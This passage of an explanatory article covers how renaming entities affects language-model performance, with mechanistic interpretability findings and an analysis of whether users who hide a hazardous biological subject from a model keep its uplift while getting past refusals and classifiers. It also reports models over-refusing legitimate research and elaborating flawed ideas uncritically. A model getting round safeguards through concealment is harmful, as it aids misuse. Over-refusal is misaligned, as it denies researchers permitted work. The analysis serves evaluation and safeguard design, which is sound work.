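| Score with the original data | 94% | 91% |
| Score with no data | 87% | 27% |
| Runs that followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Credit for the original answer after its evidence was removed | 79% | 52% |

Hiding the names lowered the models' score nearly to chance when they had no data, but by only three points when they did, so they could analyse the files well enough. With the names hidden, they followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, so bad analysis can't explain most of the earlier failures. The models must have given more weight to what they knew about the names than to the measurements. Hiding the names also raised the rate for OpenAI's models, from 53% to 93% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 53% to 87% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

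Ten questions are a small sample, but Zhang and Li accounted for this by resampling whole questions, and the difference was still too large to be due to chance. Models could answer one question correctly 80% of the time without names or data, apparently because the description was enough to identify the study. Leaving that question out changes the Claude figures only slightly, to 54% and 93%.

Keeping the original answer is sometimes defensible. When the researchers moved the activity of RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive pigment in the eye's rod cells, from rods to cones, Claude Sonnet 5 answered "rods" on the grounds that the column "looks mis-annotated". A biologist might well do the same. Someone could also read the tendon question, about which marker "was used", as a question about the published study instead of the file. But in most runs where a model kept the original answer, it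 never mentioned a conflict. The models also did not follow reversals much more often when the new result was biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of different cells.

Removing the evidence still caused errors when the gene names were hidden. When an agent couldn't find one of the four genes, it often checked the other three, found that none fitted, and chose the missing one by elimination. The fixed list of answers encouraged this. In a separate experiment with the gene names shown, Zhang and Li added an option stating that the data were insufficient. The Claude models chose it in 57% of the runs where the evidence was missing and never when the data were intact.

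### What supplied data can replace

The agents didn't need gene names because each file contained the answer and a short program could extract it. Measurements are less useful when several explanations fit them equally well. *LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models find the equations that describe how a system changes over time. Qwen3-32B had 100 rounds to improve its equations for 63 known systems from fields such as physics and biology. With the original names, it recovered 17 of them exactly. When the variables became x₀, x₁ and so on, and the prompt no longer identified the system, it recovered two.

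A variable's name can help someone choose between equations that fit the data almost equally well. Suppose one equation gives the growth rate of a population of x animals as x per year, and another gives it as x(1 − x/1000), so that growth slows as food runs short. When x is 10, the rates are 10 and 9.9, which are hard to tell apart in real measurements. When x is 800, they are 800 and 160. Someone who knows that the numbers describe animals on an island would immediately suspect that the second equation is right, but someone who sees only the label x₀ would need measurements from a larger population.

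Abhyankar and colleagues built a method that looks for such measurements. A language model suggests which mathematical operations to try, and a conventional program fits equations that use them. The method then collects new data from a starting point where the candidate equations make very different predictions. Without informative names, it found the right form for 69% of the individual equations in the 63 systems with Qwen3-32B and 71% with GPT-4o mini.

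Those percentages are not directly comparable with two systems out of 63, because they count each equation in a system separately and ignore the exact values of its coefficients. Most of the success also did not depend on the language model, since a similar method that collected new data without one found the right form for 62% of equations. Choosing the right measurements seems to have made up for most of the information the names had provided.

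Data can replace a name if they contain enough information to answer the question and the solver can find the pattern in them. A thousand examples were enough for solubility, where simple character counts capture most of the pattern, but not for lipophilicity, at least with models from 2025. The standard method based on similar molecules reached only 0.49 on lipophilicity, so part of the difficulty probably comes from the examples rather than the language models.

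When a name is removed, the remaining data can't supply a fact they don't contain. Nobody could work out from a patient's age and symptoms that a drug renamed "Qev" raises the risk of bleeding, although records of other people who took it might show this. A person can also write the missing facts into the prompt, so that the task no longer depends on outside knowledge. But that person has to know which facts the solution needs, and finding that out may be the hardest part of the problem.

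## How do models reason with symbols they have never seen?

Even when a prompt contains all the necessary facts, a model has to connect them with the right name. Suppose a user writes that a drug called Qev raises the risk of bleeding and, ten lines later, asks whether a patient on Qev can safely have surgery. The model learned nothing about Qev in training, so it has to find the earlier sentence and apply it.

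Almost all language models are transformers, a type of neural network that can do this through a process called attention. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates the lists in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes three short lists for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token, i, with the key of each token j up to that point, and converts the results into weights aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. A closer match gives a larger weight. The head's output for token i is a weighted average of the values:

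outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

This calculation does not require names to have meanings. Even if "Qev" is a new word to the model, it is split into tokens the model has seen before, and an attention head can match those tokens with their earlier copies.

### Finding a string and copying what came next

The simplest example is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes as continuing repeated sequences. If "Dorp" came after "Qev" earlier in the text and "Qev" appears again, the head makes "Dorp" more likely to come next. If each name is one token, this takes two steps. First, a head in an earlier layer adds a record of the preceding token to each token's list of numbers, so the list for "Dorp" shows that it came after "Qev". Then, when "Qev" appears again, the induction head's query matches that record, and the head copies "Dorp".

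Switching off induction heads shows how much a model depends on them. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), small models had to learn artificial token sequences from the prompt alone. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. This is good evidence that small models need induction heads for this task. The 2022 paper makes the much broader claim that these heads play a major role whenever large models learn from a prompt.

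### Keeping facts attached to the right name

When a text describes several people or things, a model has to do more than copy the next token. If Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, the model has to track which person goes with which country. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this with something like matching labels. The model adds one list of numbers, a "binding ID", to its representations of both Alice and France, and a different one to those of Bob and Thailand. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country with the matching binding ID.

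To test this, they swapped the labels inside a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model without changing the text. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer.

| Labels swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The two countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The two people's | 0% | 1% |
| Both pairs | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one pair broke the connection, and swapping both restored it, because Alice and France then had matching labels again. Random changes had almost no effect. These results are strong causal evidence for the labels, at least in short texts about two people. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method.

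Longer lists are harder for models to handle. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on sentences such as "Pete loves jam" and "Ann loves pie". Earlier research suggested that models find the answer mainly by its position in the list. In lists of 20 items, position explained a small Gemma model's behaviour at the beginning and end, but only about 20% of it in the middle. The models relied more on the words themselves there. This might partly explain why models struggle with problems that contain many renamed objects, but the experiments used familiar words and didn't test that.

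Facts that change are even harder for models to track. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of seven boxes, then instructions to put objects in, take them out or move them. They trained simple classifiers to read the objects' locations from the numbers inside CodeLlama-13B at the end of the text. For objects mentioned in the text, the classifiers found the right location less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. But they were right nearly 90% of the time about whether an object was in the box named in the question, compared with 50% by chance. The model apparently gathered the relevant facts only when it reached the question, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes.

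This shortcut causes errors. When an instruction removes an object from a box, the model attaches a tag that makes it less likely to name that object, whichever box the question is about. Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict new kinds of mistakes and confirmed that models made them.

Newer models may be overcoming some of these limits. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave models the sentences "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks" and asked what Bob prepares. The answer is drinks, but a model has to attach the word "food" to both Alice's preparing and Bob's consuming. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several others struggled with such sentences, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled them. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that newer models have better ways of binding facts to names, but they couldn't look inside those models to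 check.

### Completing a pattern of random tokens

Binding connects a name with its properties, but reasoning also requires applying a rule to new names. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied one of the simplest cases. Their prompts contained two complete sequences and one unfinished one, all made of random tokens:

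- iac, ilege, iac
- ptest, yi, ptest
- ks, ixe, ?

The third item repeats the first, a pattern known as ABA, so the answer is "ks". If the third item had repeated the second (ABB), the answer would be "ixe". The tokens are unrelated outside the prompt, so their identities give no clue to the answer. Llama-3.1 70B solved 95% of these problems.

Yang and colleagues identified three stages in how it did so:

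1. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" match the third item of each complete sequence with its earlier copy. They record the copy's position, which amounts to marking the item as A or B.
2. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the marks from the complete sequences to predict that the next item should be an A.
3. In the later layers, "retrieval heads" find the A in the unfinished sequence and copy it, which gives "ks".

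The main test was to copy the output of particular heads from one prompt into another. The two prompts, each shortened here to one complete sequence, had the same answer but different rules.

| Rule | Complete sequence | Unfinished sequence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac, ilege, iac | ks, ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege, iac, iac | ixe, ks | ks |

Both complete sequences end in "iac" and both answers are "ks", so if the heads represented only the tokens, copying their output from the second prompt into the first shouldn't change the answer. If they represented the rule, the first prompt should now follow ABB and its answer should become "ixe". Copying the output of heads in the first two stages pushed the model towards "ixe". Another pair of prompts, with the same rule but the last two tokens swapped, showed that the retrieval heads carried the actual token.

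The model also needed these heads. When Yang and colleagues switched off the most important heads of any one type, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off the other heads had the same effect only when almost all of them were off. A classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on completely different tokens, so part of the representation didn't depend on which tokens were in the prompt.

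All three stages appeared in every Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 model tested. The older GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and showed no clear sign of the first stage. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel found the same stages in three model families, even when a prompt had too few examples for the model to do well. Copying internal activity from prompts with more examples raised accuracy on one-example prompts from 17% to 88%.

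This is the best evidence that a language model can treat an unfamiliar token as a variable. But the outputs of the heads in the first two stages still contained traces of the particular tokens, so it doesn't show that a model's reasoning is fully independent of names. Yang and colleagues suggest that these traces might explain content effects, but haven't tested that.

The task also requires very little reasoning. The researchers found a similar three-stage structure when models solved letter-string analogies, but Llama-3.1 70B gets worse at these analogies as the alphabet becomes less familiar. Evidently, a model can have the right mechanism and still not use it reliably. Nobody has traced these stages through a renamed planning problem with hundreds of steps.

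### How models learn to use arbitrary symbols

Early experiments tested this with labels. A prompt might show several film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and ask for the label of another review. A researcher can replace the labels with meaningless names such as "foo" and "bar", or make them misleading by swapping them, so that favourable reviews are labelled "negative".

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that small models ignored flipped labels and relied on the words' ordinary meanings. Large models could follow the flipped labels and were also better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" from the examples. Training models to follow instructions made them better at learning new labels, but it strengthened their reliance on ordinary meanings even more. However, *In-Context Learning Learns Label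 Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with the original ones.

Symbol tuning trains models on examples whose usual labels have been replaced with arbitrary symbols, so the models have to work out the task from the examples. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes training four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM this way, using 22 datasets and about 30,000 symbols. The models improved on tasks they hadn't seen in training, especially when the prompt had no instructions or helpful labels. On some datasets, they also regained the ability to follow flipped labels, which instruction training had weakened.

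*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) helps explain why this kind of training works. Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns, changed the internal representation of the rule, and measured how often the answer switched to match. It never switched with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, switched 5% of the time with 100, and switched almost every time with 500 or more. Adding more rules also raised the rate, from 5% to 95% with 100 tokens.

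The networks with small vocabularies could still reach high accuracy by learning statistics about particular tokens. Li and Webb showed the weakness of this method by training networks in which some tokens appeared only as A and others only as B, then swapping the roles. When every token had a fixed role in training, networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed after the swap, but those with much larger vocabularies succeeded. Their test resembles the flipped-label test, except that the tokens had no meaning beyond their roles in training.

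A network without attention also learned to represent the rule and passed the same tests. So although transformers use attention to handle unfamiliar symbols, a network could do so without it. Li and Webb conclude that varied training data matters more than network design. That is well supported for their small networks but is still a conjecture for large language models. Their networks also reproduced only the first of the three stages and applied the rule in a different way. Taylor Webb co-wrote both this study and the one by Yang and colleagues, and he defended GPT-3 and GPT-4 in the dispute over letter strings.

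Training on symbols with no fixed meaning can teach a model to do more than copy. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on equations in which the letters stood for different elements in each sequence. If "dc = c", for example, then in the type of algebra they used, d must leave every element unchanged, so "dp" equals p. The main model solved 99% of problems that required this step when it had 50 equations to work from, and 97% of those that could be solved by eliminating wrong answers. But it solved only 60% of the problems that required chaining several equations together, and it did no better with 100 equations. The model had to answer immediately, so it couldn't write down intermediate results.

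### Guessing what a nonsense word means

A model can also try to guess what an unfamiliar word stands for. It can use "Qev" as a variable without guessing, but a correct guess lets it draw on what it knows about the real subject.

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in ordinary texts with nonsense. They kept the word order, common words such as "the" and "with", and endings such as "-ing". "He dragged a second chair" became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". A model given this sentence and the surrounding text, which was also full of nonsense words, translated it as "He dragged a spare chair".

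Each word's position in a sentence limits what it could mean. "Dwushed" is probably something a person did, and "zawk" is probably an object. Thousands of meanings remain possible, but the same words reappear in other sentences, and each use rules out more meanings. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas argue that models match the resulting structure to patterns they learned from ordinary text.

Their examples suggest that models recover the general subject much better than the details. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the subject of one passage, federal law overriding state law, but its translation used cigarette warnings as the example instead of hearing aid labels. The original passage came from a published study, so the model may have seen it in training. A sports article from the day of the test avoids that problem. Gemini recognised that the article was about an American football player's new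 contract, helped by the numbers, which the researchers had left unchanged. But it named the wrong teams and described seven mediocre years as "steady growth".

Restoring one real name can make a model's translation much more accurate. OpenAI's o3 mistranslated a post asking whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw as a question about the flavouring MSG in the United States. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", o3 gave a nearly correct translation, a question about Dutch smoked beef.

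Gemini 3 Pro recovered most of the legal passage even after every content word was replaced with "BLANK". This removes information that nonsense words preserve, because the reader can no longer tell which words are repeated. The model must have filled the gaps using knowledge of American law, or possibly a memory of the passage itself. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas think it more likely that models reconstruct the passage than remember it, since no model they tested recovered the mention of hearing aids.

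Models can replace some of this background knowledge by learning from use. The researchers also had models play *The Gostak*, a text-based game written almost entirely in invented words. Without internet access, the models couldn't translate the words at first. After ten minutes of play, one had worked out that "dape" meant a valid command, because the game kept rejecting its attempts with the message "That's not a dape I recognise."

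These examples show that models can recover meaning from structure, but not how often they do. The paper gives only a rough measure of similarity for 150 passages and leaves the full results for later. Its explanation is also a conjecture, because the researchers examined only the models' answers, not the computations behind them. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) makes the related argument that the best models do well at everyday reasoning because they form abstractions suited to the task, not because their representations are more abstract. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' findings. Completing an ABA pattern only requires noticing which tokens are the same, while translating nonsense requires detailed knowledge of how real words are used.

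### Why written working helps, and why it costs more

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out before producing the next token. Writing an intermediate result gets around this limit, because the model can read it back and start the next step from there. Tang and colleagues cite several theoretical studies that support this explanation. It also fits the algebra results, since writing intermediate results should help most with tasks like chaining equations. Todd and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

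Written working could also help a model by letting it record what unfamiliar names mean. Suppose a planning problem calls the action of picking up a block "tltezi". Once a model works out what the action does, it can write "tltezi means pick up", and its attention heads can later copy the meaning from that note instead of working it out again from the rules. The model can also write down where every block is after each move, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the current arrangement from all the earlier moves.

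QwQ-32B wrote such translations when it recognised renamed Blocksworld problems. But a model that understands a problem well may be more likely both to write a translation and to solve the problem, so this doesn't prove that the translations caused its success. A better test would be to change a translation partway through the model's reasoning and see whether the plan changes to match. Correct translations are not always enough, as DeepSeek-R1's failures with misleading names showed. It may have struggled partly because it had to keep converting between two sets of names.

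The extra working can use many tokens. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and each step mentions three names. Writing the names once takes 300 tokens if each name is a single token, but 1,800 if each is a random string of six tokens. A model that also describes the new state after every step will repeat many of those names. Working out the rules, checking translations and correcting mistakes add more tokens. This is probably why even models that solve renamed problems tend to write more, but it is unknown how much each of these contributes.

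## How much help could a model give someone who hides what the work is for?

The tests so far measure how much a model's score changes when the names in a problem are changed, but the risk of misuse depends on uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's chances of success. A model might keep 94% of its score on renamed problems, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in planning, and still add nothing for someone who could find the same answers in a textbook. It is also possible that a model that loses half its score could still help someone complete a project they had no chance of finishing alone.

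As a formula:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best alternative)

Not all researchers use the word this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. The result also depends on what the model is compared with. Most trials compare the model with today's internet, but Anthropic's biology tests of April 2026 compared its model with the tools available in 2023. That comparison also counts the help earlier models provided, so it can give a larger figure for the same model.

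### What trials with people have found

The largest laboratory trial so far took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience and spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five standard tasks, which the researchers chose to stand in for more dangerous work. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content) switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

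On the trial's main measure, completing the three core tasks, four of the 77 participants with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Nine successes in total were too few to measure the models' effect well. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Models from mid-2025 therefore probably give novices a modest benefit, and are unlikely to give them a very large one.

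Scores on written tests had suggested that models would help more. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practising and can't easily get from text. Hong and colleagues found some support for this, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

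Bad advice is another explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. Before any practical work, participants had to make a choice that they could work out entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several options at once and then used the wrong ones. Here is how many of the 77 remained at each stage:

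| Stage | People remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right components | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded in the laboratory | 12 | 41% |

If 56 people had been ready for the practical work, only 21% of them would have succeeded. With 29 ready, the figure is 41%, so inexperience in the laboratory explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and the researchers expect a repeat of the trial to show more uplift.

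Models already clearly help people with tasks that can be finished at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who were using them, so many participants were failing to get the models' best answers or were overruling good ones.

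Trials with trained scientists are smaller. Anthropic describes one in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports its tests of the model. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult laboratory procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible mistakes, any of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, and the 10 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, made 6.6. Every protocol contained at least one of the mistakes.

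In all of these trials, the model could read what the task was about. Developers had also removed or relaxed the safeguards in the laboratory trial and in Anthropic's, so those results describe what the models can do rather than what the public could get from them. No public trial appears to have measured uplift when participants hid the subject from the model, so any estimate of that uplift has to be inferred from trials where the subject was visible and from renaming tests without human users.

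### The case that hiding the subject limits itself

People usually consult an adviser for what they know, and hiding the subject keeps the adviser from using much of that knowledge. Gemini, for example, lost most of its ability to name diseases when it couldn't see the gene names, and better reasoning couldn't have supplied the missing facts.

A good adviser also volunteers warnings. Suppose a cook asks how to combine "liquid A" with "liquid B" and doesn't know that B curdles A. A model can't warn the cook if it doesn't know that A is milk and B is lemon juice. Models are not very good at objecting even when they know the subject. In another of Anthropic's trials in April 2026, graders noticed cases in which Mythos Preview elaborated on a user's unworkable idea without questioning it. Hiding the subject would remove information that the model needs to recognize such problems.

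The person must also decide which facts about the real problem to include, state them correctly in the new vocabulary, and turn the answer back into real materials and actions. Each step requires some understanding of the subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the company's own fellows in science and engineering used the model without hiding the subject and still found they had to rely on their expertise to phrase questions that drew out useful information. The card also reports that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors forward.

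Errors also compound over a long project, as they did in the table of 77 participants. One stage had a pass rate of 88%, but only 16% of the people who started reached the end. If hiding the subject lowered the success rate a little at every stage, the overall rate would fall by much more.

This leads to an argument that the people who can hide the subject from a model gain the least from using it. A novice most needs the model's knowledge but is least able to translate the problem into terms that hide its subject. An expert can translate it, but is also the person best able to do the work without the model.

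### The case that an expert keeps most of the help

The opposing argument starts from closed tasks, on which the strongest models did almost as well when the names changed, both in planning and in analysing cell data. An expert can turn other tasks into closed ones by supplying the missing facts. Experts can also check the model's answers, so a few extra mistakes would slow them down without necessarily ruining the project.

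The claim that experts have little to gain is also doubtful. In tests of Mythos 5.1, biology experts gave it a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert gave it a 4, the rating for insights comparable to a world-leading specialist's. Anthropic (June 2026) judged that a version of the earlier Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", who are the most likely to have experts.

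Measuring only the chance of success can miss part of this benefit. An expert who would eventually succeed anyway gets zero uplift by that measure, even if the model reduces a year of work to a month. Setting a time limit fixes the problem, because working faster then raises the chance of finishing in time.

Practical skill may not be much of an obstacle either. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on people's lack of laboratory experience to prevent harm, since basic skills can sometimes be enough to cause it. If they are right, the 2025 results for novices are a poor guide to the limits of future misuse.

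This argument is convincing for calculation, planning and data analysis, but less so for other kinds of help. The experts who tested Mythos Preview most valued how it compressed weeks of reading across several fields into one session. Several of them independently concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least, though one cautioned that this might be an illusion, because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field. Searching the literature and filling gaps in someone's knowledge both depend heavily on whether the model can identify the subject. An expert who hides the subject would probably still get help with calculation, planning and data analysis, but that is the help experts need least.

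In another test in the system card for Mythos 5.1, five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using language models, designed ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their submissions from the others, and the best team without a plant disease specialist beat one of the teams with one on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The model seems to have supplied much of the missing expertise, which was possible because the subject, plant disease, wasn't hidden from it.

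Someone who knows enough to write a complete prompt may not need much help with what remains, because the facts they supply would also help them work without a model. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, the researchers had given all the participants the key published paper, and the group without models scored 0.58 while the group with them scored 0.53. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper had already provided much of the help that a model would otherwise give. This result is only suggestive, since they also left a required section out of the participants' instructions for that task and the models sometimes refused to help.

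The two arguments therefore mostly concern different people and different parts of a project. Hiding the subject probably removes most of the help a novice would get on work that depends on knowledge, but little of the help an expert would get on closed tasks. Cases in between, such as a trained scientist working just outside their own field, are harder to judge.

### A project with five steps

A simple calculation shows how a small loss of accuracy can become a large loss of uplift. Suppose a project has five steps, all of which must succeed, and success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the others. With the subject visible, the model's user succeeds at each step with probability 0.95. With the subject hidden, this falls to 0.90. The chances of completing the project are

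0.95⁵ = 0.77

0.90⁵ = 0.59

The user keeps about 95% of the original success rate at each step and 76% over the whole project. The per-step figure is close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's retention in planning, although the planning figure is for whole problems.

The effect on uplift depends on the alternative. If the person would succeed half the time without the model, the uplift is 27 percentage points with the subject visible and nine with it hidden, so hiding the subject removes about two-thirds of the uplift. If the person would succeed only a tenth of the time without the model, the uplift falls from 67 points to 49, and only about a quarter is gone. In general, if V is the chance of success with the subject visible, H the chance with it hidden and B the chance with the best alternative, the share of the uplift lost is

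(V − H) / (V − B)

The same 18-point drop is therefore much more serious for someone with a good alternative. This supports the argument that experts have less to gain, but it also shows a weakness in the idea that hiding the subject protects against novices. Someone with almost no chance alone would keep most of the uplift if their per-step success fell only from 0.95 to 0.90. The protection depends on a novice's success falling much further than that, which is likely.

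The trial with 18 possible ruinous mistakes shows how demanding a long project is. The biologists made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, so they avoided each one about 76% of the time. If the mistakes were independent and equally likely, the chance of avoiding all 18 would be 0.76¹⁸, or about 0.7%. Anthropic treats an average below 1.8 as a notable result, but on the same assumptions, an average of 1.8 would still mean only a 15% chance of a protocol with no ruinous mistakes.

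Real steps are rarely independent. If a single misunderstanding ruins all five steps together and nothing else goes wrong, a per-step success rate of 0.90 means a 90% chance of completing the project, not the 59% calculated for independent steps. But errors with a shared cause are harder to fix by trying again, because a second attempt based on the same misunderstanding will fail in the same way.

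### What second attempts change

Suppose people can tell when a step has failed and can retry it once with the same chance of success. A step with a success rate of 0.90 then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time. The person without the model can retry too, so the alternative also improves. The table assumes that the alternative consists of five equally difficult, independent steps.

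| Attempts allowed per step | Alternative | Model, subject visible | Model, subject hidden | Share of uplift lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 77% | 59% | 67% |
| Two | 92% | 99% | 95% | 53% |
| One | 10% | 77% | 59% | 27% |
| Two | 48% | 99% | 95% | 7% |

If a second attempt is allowed, the model's help matters less to the person with the good alternative, adding only seven percentage points with the subject visible and three with it hidden. For the person with the poor alternative, the model still adds 47 points with the subject hidden, almost as many as with it visible. Retries therefore weaken the argument from compounding errors, at least where failures are obvious and easy to recover from.

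The result changes if hiding the subject also keeps people from noticing failures. Suppose the person who hides the subject gets no useful second attempt, but everyone else does. The hider's chance of success stays at 59%, so their uplift in the last row of the table would be 11 points instead of 47. In the second row, they would do better without the model. How well people notice and diagnose mistakes could therefore matter more than the model's accuracy on the first attempt.

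In the renaming tests, feedback on planning problems with misleading names helped GPT-4 only a little but helped DeepSeek-R1, a later model, a great deal. That feedback came from a computer, so it was fast, free and exact. Laboratory feedback takes days and often shows that something failed but not why. Active Site's participants could retry for eight weeks and received test results along the way, yet fewer than 7% of either group finished the core tasks.

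### When the model works out the subject

A model may also work out the hidden subject, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with some of the planning problems. It can then supply what the names would have prompted, including facts the user left out and warnings the user didn't know to ask for. This would weaken the argument that hiding the subject limits how much help the user gets.

It also gives safeguards something to recognise. A model can refuse a request if it recognises the subject, and a separate program can look for signs of that subject in the conversation, the answer or the model's written working. Instead of refusing, Claude Fable 5 can pass a biology question to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

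The five-step project gives a rough idea of which effect is larger. Suppose that re-identification restores the full 77% chance of success, but that safeguards then stop the user in a fraction s of cases and leave them with the best alternative. Recognition leaves the user worse off on average if

(1 − s)V + sB < H

which is the same as

s > (V − H) / (V − B)

The right-hand side is the share of the uplift that hiding the subject removed. If the alternative succeeds a tenth of the time, re-identification is a net loss to the user once safeguards stop 27% of recognised cases. If the alternative succeeds half the time, that threshold rises to 67%. Recognition therefore helps safeguards most where the model's uplift is largest, even if the safeguards are far from perfect.

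The calculation treats recognition by the model and recognition by the safeguards as connected, but one doesn't guarantee the other. A model might use a problem's resemblance to a familiar subject without mentioning it, which would leave less evidence for a program that only reads text. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, many systems refused legitimate research at least as often as fictional tasks that concealed a hazard, so current safeguards don't reliably tell the two apart.

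Stricter safeguards also catch more harmless requests. Fable 5's safeguards had been catching everyday questions about symptoms and test results. In August 2026 Anthropic changed them, which reduced switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. A safeguard that flagged every unfamiliar name would also catch hospitals that remove patients' names, companies that protect trade secrets, and researchers who run renaming tests.

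### What evaluators should measure

The missing experiment would randomly assign people to do the same harmless task with no model, with a model that can see the subject, or with a model that can't. Their results would give B, V and H directly. Retention alone isn't enough, because the same retention can go with a large or small loss of uplift. Evaluators could give a fourth group a correctly renamed problem, so its members wouldn't have to rename it themselves. Comparing the third and fourth groups would show how much of the loss comes from people's renaming and how much from the model.

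Such a trial should include both novices and experts and report their results separately, because averaging them would hide the disagreement the trial is supposed to settle. It would also need about 100 people per group, more than Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 77% and 59%. Small relative differences are harder to detect when success is rarer. Hong and colleagues calculated that, because success was so rare, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

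Evaluators can learn more from each participant by recording every step. When participants hide the subject of their work, useful records include which facts they left out of their prompts, how often they translated an answer wrongly, which errors they noticed, and how many attempts and hours each step took. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a study of Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience, combined success rates with observations of how people used the AI system, the internet, the equipment and each other. The reanalysis of Active Site's notebooks showed that the original counts had put many failures at the wrong step, which is a good reason to keep such records.

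Trials with people take months, and companies release new models faster than that. Tests of the model alone can fill some of the gap if evaluators run each test twice, once with the original names and once with new ones, and separate closed tasks from knowledge-dependent ones. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one recent test that would suit this well, in which OpenAI's model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments. The model can't have memorised those results, so a renamed version would mostly measure how much the model relies on general knowledge of the subject, although 21 experiments would give only a rough answer.

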